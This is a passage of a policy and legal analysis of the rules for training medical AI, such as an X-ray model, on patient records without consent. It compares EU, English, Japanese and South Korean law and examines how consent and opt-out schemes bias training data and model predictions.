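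An access body may grant a permit only for a listed purpose. One is scientific research that contributes to public health or ensures high standards in care, medicines or devices, and aims to benefit users such as patients and health professionals. This purpose expressly includes developing products and "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". Only public bodies may apply for public health work, policymaking and official statistics, but A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* confirms that industry can apply for other purposes. The X-ray project would therefore qualify if the company could show that it was likely to improve care.

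Under the EHDS regulation, access does not depend on whether getting consent would be practicable. Ballantyne and Schaefer proposed this change, and the regulation also follows them on openness. Access bodies must publish every application soon after it arrives, and every permit or refusal, with reasons, within 30 working days. But the regulation gives companies easier access without Ballantyne and Schaefer's ban on commercialising results, which was meant to justify that access.

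It does prohibit some uses of the data outright: making decisions that harm a person or group, setting insurance premiums or loan conditions, and marketing. A published finding that obese patients cost more would hardly count as a "decision", even if it fed the stigma that worries Ploug, because the term covers only those with legal, social or economic effects or a similarly significant effect on people. An insurer that raised obese patients' premiums because of the finding would break the rule.

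If the X-ray model found a tumour that the radiologist had missed, the company would have to tell the access body. The body would tell the hospital, which would inform the patient or the patient's doctor under national law. Patients can ask not to be told about such findings.

#### Opting out

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. The opt-out applies only to permits granted after the patient objects. Someone like James, who objected to a particular model, would therefore have to opt out after the application is published and before the permit is granted. This is possible in principle, but few patients are likely to read a register of applications.

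The regulation also does not require states to let patients refuse some uses while allowing others. A patient who wants a say only on commercial projects, as some did in the Danish app trial, may have to allow or refuse commercial and non-commercial research together.

A state may pass a law that overrides opt-outs in limited cases. The applicant must be a public body, or an organisation carrying out a public health task, that cannot get the data in time by other means. The purpose must be public health, policymaking, official statistics or research for important reasons of public interest. The X-ray company could not use this exception for its own product.

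States can set stricter safeguards for genetic and other molecular data, wellness apps and biobanks. They cannot add a consent requirement to the permit procedure for ordinary hospital records, so Ireland could no longer insist on consent if the X-ray company applied for a permit. Hospitals can still make their own agreements with companies under the regulation, and national rules would still govern those agreements.

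According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025), the regulation applies in general from 26 March 2027, but most of its rules on secondary use start on 26 March 2029. Those for genetic data and clinical trial data start in 2031, and the rules for connecting countries outside the EU start in 2035. If the X-ray company wanted to start now, it would need to rely on national law.

### When pseudonymised data are personal

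In the US, hospitals can avoid HIPAA's limits by giving a company coded images and keeping the list of names. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025, although the case was about a bank.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, replacing each commenter's name with a code that only the SRB could match to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU bodies, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their comments.

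The court held that the same pseudonymised file can be personal data for the sender, who holds the list that identifies people, but not for a recipient who has no reasonably likely way to identify anyone. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the sender's position when it collects the data. The SRB should therefore have told people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

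In the X-ray project, the images would remain personal data for the hospitals, which would need a legal ground and an Article 9 exception to share them and would have to tell patients about the company. The company might fall outside the GDPR if it could not get the list or match the images to other data it held. Under HIPAA, this arrangement could also free the hospitals from their duties, but under the GDPR it would not. The ruling also gives the company a reason to limit what it knows about the patients, because buying other records on them could make the images personal data in its hands.

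### When a trained model is anonymous

If the EHDS lets only results without personal data leave the secure environment, a model trained there must count as anonymous before the company that trained it can take it out and sell it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gave an opinion on this in December 2024. It rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it contains parameters instead of records. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

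- somebody extracts personal data about the people in the training set from the model
- somebody obtains such data, on purpose or by accident, by using the model

Regulators must judge each model separately and can ask for evidence, such as how well it resists known attacks. A model that only labels X-rays as normal or abnormal gives an attacker little information. A model that writes reports or simulates patients' histories, as Comet does, produces the same kind of text or events it learned from, so its developer would have to provide more evidence.

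Whether a model is anonymous also affects patients who object late. They have no data protection rights over an anonymous model, but if the model still contains their personal data, they may be entitled to have that data erased, which could mean retraining. According to the opinion, a developer's unlawful use of data in training can also make later use of the model unlawful, but generally not if the model is truly anonymous. A developer who broke the rules while collecting the data could therefore end up with a usable product, which creates an awkward incentive. Regulators can still fine the developer and, in serious cases, order it to delete the dataset or the model.

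### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering changes to these rules in the data part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The member states' governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The changes are not yet law. Cornelißen reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and that the institutions must then negotiate.

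The Council wants the GDPR to state that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Many already do so, as Cornelißen points out, but it was disputed whether the law allowed it. This would change little for the X-ray project, because legitimate interests satisfy only Article 6, and the company would still need an exception under Article 9. The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data that get into AI training sets despite efforts to keep them out, but this would not cover a collection of X-rays, because the health data in it are included deliberately.

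Its proposed research exception to the duty to inform patients matters more. If the exception is adopted, hospitals that collected the data themselves could also claim an exemption where informing patients would take disproportionate effort.

The Commission also wanted to write the relative view of personal data into the GDPR's definition. The Council kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). *EDPS v SRB* would still apply, since the court was interpreting the existing concept, but companies would have to argue each case on its facts.

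### Confidentiality in England

The UK's version of the GDPR has the same basic structure, and a 2025 act states that commercial research can count as scientific. For health records, the common law duty of confidentiality is often the greater obstacle. Someone who receives information in confidence, such as a doctor, may normally disclose it only with consent, under a legal power or duty, or where an overriding public interest requires it. This duty applies even when there is a ground for using the records under data protection law.

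The duty of confidence protects only information that identifies someone. A company called Source Informatics wanted to buy prescription data from pharmacists, without patients' names, to help drug companies with marketing. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held that pharmacists who took part would not breach confidence, because the patients' privacy was not at stake. Consent was therefore unnecessary, even for a commercial use, as long as nobody could identify the patients.

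Researchers who need identifiable records and cannot ask patients for consent can apply for support under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. This section lets the government set aside the duty of confidentiality for medical purposes, including research, through the Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002. The Health Research Authority decides research applications after taking advice from the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which has lay and professional members. The project also needs an ethics committee's approval.

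The use must improve patient care or serve the public interest, and there must be no reasonably practicable alternative, given the cost and the available technology. Applicants must therefore explain why they could not ask for consent or use anonymous data. The advisory group also expects them to involve patients, publicise the project and give people a way to object. Support lifts only the duty of confidentiality, so researchers must still comply with data protection law.

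These rules make it hard for outside researchers even to ask for consent. The UK Health Security Agency treats any identifying data it releases under the 2002 regulations as confidential patient information, including contact details with no medical content, according to its *Approval standards and guidelines*. Researchers who want patients' addresses to ask for consent may therefore first need permission to obtain them without consent. A hospital that writes to its own patients avoids this problem.

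### The National Data Opt-Out

The National Data Opt-Out, introduced in 2018, lets patients in England refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. This single choice covers both, so a patient can't refuse commercial research alone. The separate Type 1 opt-out stops a GP practice from sharing identifiable records for purposes other than care. Understanding Patient Data's *Live and forthcoming policy debates* reports that people often don't know the difference between the two opt-outs.

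The national opt-out generally applies when researchers rely on section 251. It does not apply in several other situations:

- **Consent:** a patient who has opted out can still agree to a particular study.
- **Data that do not identify patients:** officials told a public panel in February 2026 that the opt-out covers only identifiable information. Whether pseudonymised data fall under it depends on guidance from the data protection regulator, according to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026).
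- **Disease registers:** NHS England's *National data opt-out* excludes the national registers of cancer, rare diseases and congenital anomalies. Patients have to opt out of these separately.
- **The Federated Data Platform:** the opt-out does not currently apply to this system, which connects data across the health service, according to Ahmed (2026), in *NHS*, a minister's written answer to Parliament.

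Ministers can also make exceptions to the opt-out, and Understanding Patient Data notes that there are now more of them. The opt-out may not cover data without names, which most AI training uses and which developers find easiest to use. Patients who opt out may reasonably think that their records are kept out of AI training when they are not.

### The 2026 Direction on GP records

During the pandemic, NHS England collected coded data from GP records across the country for Covid purposes. In February 2026 the health secretary directed it to share the data for other research. The campaign group medConfidential writes in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the original "Covid only" promise had been "formally torn up".

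The official documents describe a narrower change. According to Gray's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026), an approved study can get data only on its own participants, who must have given explicit consent to sharing it with that study or had someone give it on their behalf. The one exception is for participants who lack the capacity to decide, where the Mental Capacity Act permits the research. NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) lists the same conditions, and *GP patient data to be made available for research*, an article in the GP magazine *Pulse*, describes the scheme as opt-in.

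Three large studies applied first: UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England. NHS England audited how they had obtained consent, and a group that included the National Data Guardian and doctors' representatives was satisfied with the result. Other researchers may use the data only in a secure data environment.

The direction therefore did not open the general population's records to AI developers. medConfidential is right that the government changed the terms on which it had collected the data, and patients who remember the promise may trust the next one less. But it is hard to say that the change wronged people who had asked for their records to go to a study. It is less clear how much their consent covers, since UK Biobank's volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010, long before anybody trained general medical models on GP records.

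A separate direction matters more for patients who have not given any consent. Pulse reports that the direction lets approved users analyse pseudonymised GP data for research and other specified purposes inside the systems of GPs' software suppliers. GP practices remain in charge of the data and must approve access first.

### The Health Bill

The UK government's Health Bill, published in May 2026, would create a single patient record combining everyone's health and social care information in England. The bill was still before Parliament on 1 December, when PoliticsHome published *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026). According to the government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), patients should be able to see a core part of the record from 2028, and the full record should cover the whole population by 2030.

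The single patient record is meant for direct care. The bill creates no new power to use it for research, so researchers would still need an existing legal route such as the 2002 regulations. But developers would find one national record much easier to use than hundreds of local ones. Understanding Patient Data's *Single Patient Record Second Reading Briefing* (2026) says the record could in time support AI development, and notes that the government is reviewing the national opt-out and may reform the 2002 regulations. The bill could therefore lead to much wider use of the record if ministers later loosen the legal routes.

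The Health Foundation, a health policy charity, published *Briefing* (2026) for the bill's committee stage in the House of Lords. The charity criticises the government for leaving opt-outs and other patient controls to later regulations, and compares this with care.data. The comparison is fair on the opt-out, although care.data was for research and planning from the start.

The bill would also end the separation between NHS England and the health department. A second fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), explains that NHS England's data powers would pass to the health secretary, who could disclose information for research. The bill would also replace the law's references to collecting and analysing data with "processing", partly to make future uses of AI clearer. The government says the strict rules on access would stay the same.

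NHS England must now have regard to the health secretary's guidance on protecting patient data, which calls for an independently chaired advisory group. The health secretary would have no equivalent duty to follow it, or to report each year on the use of the data powers. The government argues that Parliament can question ministers directly. That is a real check, but Parliament can't examine individual data requests as an advisory group can. Each GP practice is now legally responsible for its patients' records, and Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, similarly fears that control would move from clinicians to politicians.

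### The X-ray project in England

The X-ray project would probably need neither consent nor section 251 support in England. Hospital staff with proper access to the records would replace the names with codes and remove identifying details from the reports, so the company would get only images and text that it could not trace to anyone. If the controls were good enough, no confidential information would leave the hospitals and the National Data Opt-Out would not apply. The project would still need the hospitals' agreement, a legal basis under data protection law and approval as health service research. It would usually not need ethics committee review, because the researchers could not identify the patients.

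The reports are the most likely source of problems, because any that still named a patient would be confidential. The hospitals might prefer to have the company's engineers remove identifying details, but the engineers would then see identifiable records, so the hospitals would need section 251 support. The advisory group would probably ask why hospital staff could not do the work.

Patients who had opted out nationally might be surprised to find their X-rays in the dataset. The hospitals could voluntarily leave out these X-rays before removing the names, without making the model much worse. Doing so would follow those patients' wishes more closely than relying on the legal definition of confidential information.

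### Japan and South Korea

Japan's privacy law treats medical history as sensitive and normally requires consent before a hospital shares it. The law makes exceptions for academic research and public health, and national ethics guidelines let researchers use existing records if a committee approves and a public notice gives patients a chance to object. *Comparison of Amplicon-Based Next-Generation Sequencing Testing and Immunohistochemical Staining* gives only its retrospective design as the reason for waiving written consent. A US or Canadian committee would also have to find that asking patients for consent was impracticable.

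A second route, open since 2018, suits companies better. Hospitals may pass identifiable records to government-certified processors after notifying patients and giving them a chance to opt out. The processor combines records from many hospitals, anonymises them and supplies them to researchers and companies. Since 2024 it can also supply pseudonymised records, which keep more detail, to users that have their own certification. The X-ray company could get its images this way without receiving patients' names, but the hospitals would have to notify each patient, not just post a notice online. Hospitals can easily notify new patients but would find it hard to notify people last X-rayed in 2012.

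Since 2020, South Korea's privacy law has allowed the use of pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archives in the public interest. The research can be privately funded and aimed at developing a product. Only designated institutions may link data from different organisations, and trying to identify anyone is illegal. Under government guidelines for health data, hospitals should have a review board check the pseudonymisation and the planned use. The law doesn't require an opt-out, and many of a patient's usual rights, including the right to demand that processing stop, don't apply to data used under this rule. The X-ray project would fit the rule well, and a patient who objected would have few legal means to stop it.

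### The rules side by side

The table gives the main routes for using records without consent.

| Jurisdiction | Who decides | Main test | Patient's right to refuse | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ethics committee or privacy board; for de-identified data, the hospital | Minimal risk; research impracticable without a waiver | No general opt-out; a refusal of broad consent binds committees, but only for identifiable records | May use records; hospitals may sell de-identified data freely, but not identifiable data for profit |
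| Canada | Ethics committee | Identifiable data essential; harm unlikely; asking impossible or impracticable; in Ontario, also public interest | Researchers must respect known objections | No ban; Ontario committees can weigh commercial terms as part of the public interest |
| Australia | Ethics committee | Low risk; benefits justify not asking; asking impracticable; for private providers, public interest substantially outweighs privacy | No general opt-out; a likely refusal counts against a waiver | May use records, but may not deprive patients of money they are entitled to |
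| EU, under the GDPR | Hospital, and in some countries a committee or regulator | Set by national law, with safeguards; often public interest and disproportionate effort | Right to object, with exceptions; some countries add an opt-out | May rely on the research exception if national law allows |
| EU, under the EHDS (mostly from 2029) | Health data access body | Listed purpose; data necessary; no need to show that asking is impracticable | Opt-out from later permits; states may override it for certain public tasks | May train algorithms and develop products, but not use the data for marketing or insurance decisions |
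| England | Health Research Authority, advised by the Confidentiality Advisory Group; for data that identify nobody, mainly the hospital | Medical purpose; public interest or better care; no practicable alternative | National opt-out, generally for identifiable data only | May apply; easiest with data that identify nobody |
| Japan | Ethics committee, or a government-certified processor | Research exception with public notice, or individual notice before records go to a processor | Opt-out in both cases | May get anonymised data from processors, or pseudonymised data if certified |
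| South Korea | Hospital, usually with a data review board | Pseudonymised data; statistics, research or public interest archives | No general opt-out | May use data for research, including product development |

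## Whether asking for consent distorts the data and the model

Researchers who apply for a waiver often argue that asking patients would distort the data as well as cost too much. Some rules accept distortion as a reason to go without consent. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Dutch code of conduct for health research does so if asking would bring a low or selective response that researchers cannot correct for. Ploug replies that bias does not create a duty to share data. That reply does not settle how much the patients who agree differ from the rest, or whether a model's developers can correct for the difference.

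### Who agrees

The Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network set out to collect the records of stroke patients in hospitals across Canada, with each patient's written consent. Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that 39% of eligible patients joined in the first phase and 51% in the second. Of those who joined, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not. Many of the sickest patients were presumably never well enough to consent. Obtaining consent also took up a quarter of the budget, according to *Ethical issues in implementation research*. The registry gave up its follow-up surveys and record linkage because of this selection bias, and later switched to de-identified records under a waiver.

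Other studies also found differences, but not the same ones. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies that had asked patients for access to their records. Of 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% agreed, with rates from 37% to 93% in individual studies. All six studies that looked at health found a difference between participants and non-participants. Participants had more disability or other illness in two of these studies and less disability in two others. Women were less likely than men to agree in four studies, more likely in two, and equally likely in six. A developer therefore can't rely on the differences found in another project to correct for bias in their own.

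Most of the 17 studies did not record why people were missing. The reason matters because failing to ask patients is an organisational problem that more staff might fix, whereas refusal is the patient's decision. In the stroke registry, a change in how staff recruited patients removed the age difference between participants and non-participants, but women then became less likely to take part.

The clearest comparison of opt-in and opt-out is a randomised trial in South Australia, one of 15 studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed. Researchers wrote to 1,129 mothers about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records, and 21% of the opt-in group agreed, while 96% of the opt-out group stayed in. The mothers who opted in were older, better educated and better paid than those who did not, but the opt-out group showed no such differences. *Ethical issues in implementation research*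 describes a second randomised comparison, among people with angina, in which 38% responded under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, and the opt-out group was in poorer health. That study counted who came to a clinic, which takes much more effort than leaving a record in a database.

How staff ask also makes a large difference. In the opt-in studies, an average of 57% of patients agreed when asked by post, 86% when asked in conversation, and 90% when asked during registration or intake. These averages come from very different groups of patients, so they are only a rough guide. Still, one British stroke study got consent for 99% of 1,061 patients. Staff gave inpatients a leaflet and then asked them in person, and relatives answered for the 6% who could not decide. Asking stroke patients for consent therefore doesn't have to produce a rate as low as the Canadian registry's.

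A high consent rate doesn't guarantee a representative dataset, though. A New Zealand breast cancer registry had consent from about 90% of 9,244 patients with invasive cancer. Among the patients without consent, 13% had cancer that had spread to other organs, compared with 3% of those who consented. On these figures, patients without consent made up about a third of all those whose cancer had spread. The registry could not tell which patients without consent had refused and which had never received a form.

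At Geneva's university hospital, the skew was mostly in the opposite direction. *REPRESENT* compares the patients who signed the hospital's mailed consent form with those who never answered. The signers had a median age of 54, ten years above the others, and 7.6% of them had cancer, against 4.2%. Patients with dementia or drug abuse were less likely to sign. People who did not speak French were also less likely to sign, especially if the hospital had not translated the form into their language. In that last group, 15% signed, compared with 29% of French speakers. The study left out patients who refused, because hospital policy did not allow the use of their data even for this comparison.

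### When a skewed dataset gives wrong predictions

A dataset can differ a good deal from the patient population without making a model's predictions wrong, as long as consent depends only on the model's inputs, such as age or earlier diagnoses. If consent also depends on the outcome the model predicts, the predictions can be wrong.

Suppose smokers agree to share their records half as often as non-smokers, but smokers who agree are otherwise like smokers who don't. The dataset then has too few smokers. A model that takes smoking status as an input can still learn the correct risk for each group if it is flexible enough to fit the real pattern. A model too simple to do so will fit the non-smokers better because there are more of them in the data.

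Losing the records of patients who don't consent mainly makes estimates for small groups less precise. If a rare disease kills 10% of 1,000 patients, a developer with all their records can estimate that risk to within about two percentage points. If only 15% agree, 150 records and about 15 deaths remain, and the margin grows to about five points. The estimate is not systematically too high or too low, but a range of 5% to 15% is of little use to a doctor. Adding records from patients without the disease will not narrow it much.

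When patients' likelihood of consenting depends on their outcome, the model's predictions shift. For example, if 10,000 of 100,000 patients die, true mortality is 10%. But if the dataset includes half of the survivors (45,000 people) and only 15% of those who died (1,500 people), observed mortality is 1,500 out of 46,500, or 3.2%.

The effect on individual predictions is easiest to follow in odds, the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors:

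odds in the dataset = true odds × (share of deaths included ÷ share of survivors included)

Here the last term is 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 0.3. If inclusion depends only on whether the patient died, the same factor applies to every kind of patient. A patient whose true risk is 50% has odds of 1, which become 0.3 in the dataset, giving a predicted risk of 23%. A patient whose true risk is 10% gets a predicted risk of 3.2%. Both predictions are far too low, but the first patient still ranks above the second. A hospital that only wants to know which patients to see first could use the model as it is.

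A hospital that needs the actual risks can recalibrate the model, that is, adjust its predictions to match how often the outcome is observed. It does this by dividing all the predicted odds by 0.3. To find that number, it needs only the true death rate, from its own statistics or a death register.

This repair fails if the factor differs between groups. Suppose that in one group, perhaps people who speak another language at home, the dataset includes half of the survivors but only 5% of those who died, so the factor is 0.1. If the model can distinguish the groups, directly or from other details in the record, a member of this group with a true risk of 25% gets the same prediction as a patient from the main group with a true risk of 10%. Dividing everyone's odds by 0.3 doesn't correct the ranking across groups. The hospital would have to know the death rate in each group and recalibrate the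 predictions for each group separately.

An opt-out usually removes far fewer people. If 5% of the 100,000 object and their death rate is 20%, twice the average, the dataset loses 1,000 deaths and 4,000 survivors. Mortality among the remaining 95,000 is then 9.5% instead of 10%, and the factor is about 0.94.

| True risk | Predicted risk, main group (factor 0.3) | Predicted risk, second group (factor 0.1) | Predicted risk under the opt-out (factor 0.94) |
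|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 23.9% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 9.1% | 48.5% |
| 99% | 96.7% | 90.8% | 98.9% |

The last row is relevant to the X-ray project. A model that looks for a collapsed lung is often close to certain, because the answer is visible in the image. If patients with collapsed lungs were much less likely to agree, the model would still recognise the obvious cases and would mainly underestimate the chance of a collapsed lung in doubtful ones. Comet's forecasts of events years ahead are rarely that certain, so consent bias can distort them more.

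### Signs that agreement follows the outcome

Comparing the age and sex of patients who consent with those who don't cannot show whether consent depends on the outcome. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026) had a rare chance to check this in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, because a veterans' hospital in Durham, North Carolina, had a waiver to study the records of all its prostate biopsy patients. The hospital had also asked the same men to join a separate study that required written consent, a blood sample and questionnaires. Of 2,202 men, 1,238 consented and 964 did not, and the researchers could see the biopsy results of both groups.

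The biopsy found cancer in 58% of the men who consented and 69% of those who did not, so the men who consented had 0.61 times the odds of cancer. Differences in age, blood tests and prostate size did not explain the gap, since adjusting for them lowered the odds ratio to 0.41. That figure may be too low, because the same adjustment done separately by race gives 0.53 for non-Black men and 0.78 for Black men, and one would expect the combined result to fall between the two.

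These ratios overstate the damage to a dataset because they compare the men who consented with the men who did not. Of all 2,202 men, 63% had cancer. Of those who consented, 58% did, so for a developer restricted to their records, the factor from the formula above would be about 0.81. This distortion is much milder than in the invented example, mainly because more than half of the men with cancer consented.

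The results by race are more troubling, because a check of the dataset's racial make-up would have missed the problem. Black and non-Black men consented at nearly the same rate. But among non-Black men, those who consented had about half the odds of low-grade cancer of those who declined, while among Black men there was no clear difference. A model trained on the consenting men would therefore tend to understate the risk of low-grade cancer for non-Black men but not for Black men, and a single recalibration could not correct it for both groups. The men were asked to give blood and fill in questionnaires, so asking only to use their records might have produced a weaker effect.

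The same thing may have happened in Geneva. About 2% of the signers and 2% of the patients who never answered died after the hospital sent the form, even though the signers were older and had more cancer and heart disease. Among patients of the same age and with the same illnesses, those who signed may well have been in better health. This is a guess, because *REPRESENT* gives no adjusted comparison of deaths.

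### UK Biobank and Delphi-2M

UK Biobank, a research collection of health data on about 500,000 volunteers, shows how much a consented dataset can differ from the general population. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 and that 5.45% joined. Participation was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of participants smoked, compared with 22% in a national survey. At ages 70 to 74, participants' death rates were lower than those of the general population, by 46.2% for men and 55.5% for women.

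Researchers call this the healthy-volunteer effect. Joining UK Biobank meant travelling to an assessment centre, answering long questionnaires and giving samples, so the figures are better evidence about volunteering for a study than about agreeing to the use of a hospital record. They are still directly relevant to medical AI because developers train models on UK Biobank data.

One of these is Delphi-2M, which learns from sequences of diagnoses much as Comet does. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025). It uses a person's diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking to estimate their rates of death and of more than 1,000 diseases. The researchers measured its accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to someone who went on to develop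 a disease than to someone who did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 on participants who were not in its training data, and 0.70 when predicting ten years ahead.

An AUC measures only ranking, so it would be the same if every predicted risk were far too low. Shmatko and colleagues also checked the predicted rates, which closely matched the number of cases in each five-year age band. But this check used other UK Biobank participants, who were just as unusually healthy. A model that matches volunteers well will underestimate deaths in the general population unless its inputs account for why volunteers live longer. Delphi-2M's inputs account for some of the difference because they include smoking and weight, but they omit deprivation, which strongly affected who joined.

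If the model's inputs explained none of the gap in death rates between UK Biobank participants and the population, a developer would have to multiply the predicted death rates at ages 70 to 74 by about 1.9 for men and 2.2 for women. Other outcomes would need different multipliers, because lung cancer was much rarer among participants than in the population, while prostate cancer was more common. A model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases may need a separate correction for nearly every one.

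UK Biobank also has no records of people who died before the age of 40, because participants had to be at least 40 to join. The training data for a model that learns from their histories from birth onwards therefore includes childhood illnesses but no childhood deaths.

Shmatko and colleagues then tested Delphi-2M, without changing its parameters, on registers covering 1.93 million people in Denmark. This is a much better test than one on more volunteers, because population registers do not depend on who signs up for a study. It can show whether the patterns the model learned hold elsewhere, but it cannot measure consent bias by itself, since Danish and British patients also differ in their health, their doctors and how hospitals record diagnoses. To isolate the effect of consent, someone would have to train one copy of a model on all of a hospital's patients and another on only those who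 had consented, then test both on everybody.

Delphi-2M can also generate invented patient histories, which other developers could use for training instead of real records. That may help with privacy, but the invented patients follow the disease rates of UK Biobank, so models trained on them would reproduce its bias.

Fry and colleagues maintain that a study can measure the link between a risk factor and a disease correctly without a representative sample. Smoking, for example, damages the lungs of volunteers as well as those of other people. *Cross-classification between self-rated health and health status* cites some support for this from a comparison of UK Biobank with 18 other long-term studies that had more usual response rates. The links between risk factors and disease ran in the same direction but differed in size, and a model that gives a doctor a percentage needs both to be right.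 The other studies also consisted of people who had agreed to take part, so the comparison can't rule out a bias that all of them share.

### Weighting and better recruitment

Weighting is the standard way to correct a sample. If people from deprived areas joined half as often as others, each of them counts double in the analysis. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* applies this to UK Biobank, using census records of 687,491 people who would have been eligible. In the census, 9.3% reported poor health, compared with 4.4% of participants. Weighting lowered participants' average age from 59.5 to 56.2, against 55.9 in the census, and their average education from 13.6 years to 12.9, against 12.6. This removed about nine-tenths of the gap in age and seven-tenths of the gap in education.

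A developer could use the same weights in training, so that mistakes on under-represented people count more. Weights based on age and education correct for differences in age and education, and in whatever correlates with them. They would not have corrected the Durham dataset, where consent was correlated with cancer even among men with similar recorded characteristics.

Developers can also weight by outcome if they know the true rates. In the invented example, each included death would count for 6.7 people and each survivor for two, which restores a mortality of 10%. But the model would still learn from only 1,500 of the 10,000 deaths. The method also assumes that those 1,500 resemble the other 8,500. In the stroke registry, that assumption would have been doubtful. Someone who dies within hours of a stroke has less chance to sign a consent form than someone who dies after three weeks, and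 the two may have had different kinds of stroke.

All of these corrections depend on information about people who did not agree. The UK Biobank weights come from the census. Fry and colleagues could compare participants with invited people who never joined only because UK Biobank had permission to keep the age, sex, area and deprivation score of those who never joined. The Durham researchers had a waiver. This is awkward for anyone who thinks hospitals must always ask first, although they could reasonably accept the use of anonymous totals, such as deaths per age group, and still object to the release of individual records.

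Targeted recruitment needs less information. Kho and colleagues recommend a waiver for most records research. Where the law rules that out, they advise researchers to collect a few important facts about all eligible patients, compare those who agree with the rest during recruitment, and try harder to recruit the missing groups. Geneva's figures suggest translating the consent form into more languages as a first step. Unlike weighting, targeted recruitment adds real patients from the groups least represented in the training data, but it works only for patients whom a hospital can still ask.

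Defenders of consent also reply that medical records never represented the population fairly. People who cannot afford a doctor, or avoid doctors, leave few records under any consent rule. Models also have problems unrelated to consent. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the Korean AI company VUNO, note in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* that hospital models often lose accuracy at new sites. They cite a commercial product, cleared for sale in Europe, that performed so badly at another hospital that it needed retraining. If each hospital has to test and adjust a model anyway, it can correct some of the bias caused by asking for consent at the same time.

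This is a good reason to reject the claim that data collected without consent are unbiased. It is weaker evidence that consent bias is harmless, because consent bias can add to the bias already in the records. In several of the studies, poorer patients who already have thinner records were also less likely to agree. A hospital that adjusts a model to its own patients also needs to know what happened to all of them, including those who would have said no.

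### How much an opt-out distorts

There is much less research on opt-outs. Only two of the 15 studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed used an opt-out. One was the Australian trial. In the other, from Minnesota, 3.2% of 2,463 patients refused, and the law at the time let researchers treat silence as agreement. The people who refused were older, but their health was no different.

England's national opt-out covers far more people than UK Biobank. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) found that 4.97% of patients had opted out by the end of June 2021. The rate was 6.4% among people in their thirties and 2.8% among those aged 90 or over, and slightly higher for women than for men. It ranged from 2.3% to 11.4% across local health areas, with no clear link to deprivation. In UK Biobank, by contrast, deprived areas were badly under-represented.

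Tazare and colleagues worry that opt-outs can reduce a study's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real change, and can create false associations. In their example of a rare cancer among 10 million adults, power falls from 80% to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do. If people with anxiety and people with a certain cancer are both more likely to opt out, the remaining data can show a link between the two conditions where none exists. Researchers cannot measure how often this happens because they may not see the records of people who opted out.

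They can, however, work out the worst case. If 10% of all patients die and 5% opt out, the death rate among the rest must lie between 5.3% and 10.5%, whoever opts out. With the same overall death rate, leaving out the 8% who refused when staff asked them at Radboud would give a range of 2% to 11%. If the hospital also left out everyone who gave no answer, the range would be 0% to 15%. Including only the 23% who signed in Geneva would give a range of 0% to 43%. Real datasets will rarely come near these limits, but they show that leaving out patients who don't answer can distort the data far more than leaving out those who refuse.

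The worst case looks more serious for small groups. If five per cent of a country opted out, they could include half of the patients with a stigmatised disease, and a model for that disease would then be as unreliable as one built under a poor opt-in scheme. A developer working on such a disease should ask the body that runs the opt-out how many patients with it have objected, if that body is allowed to disclose the number.

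### Which ways of asking the evidence counts against

The evidence is strongest against opt-in by a single letter, with silence counted as refusal. About a fifth of the mothers in South Australia and under a quarter of the patients in Geneva opted in this way, and both groups differed clearly from those who were left out. The evidence is also strong against asking for consent after the outcome has happened. Patients who have died cannot consent, so unless relatives may consent for them, a model meant to predict death would have no deaths in its training data.

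Writing to the 70,000 people in the X-ray project for consent would have both faults. An X-ray model would probably be affected less than a model of future risk, for the reason given above, but it would be trained on too few images of very ill people. For old records, consent bias is a real argument for an opt-out or a waiver.

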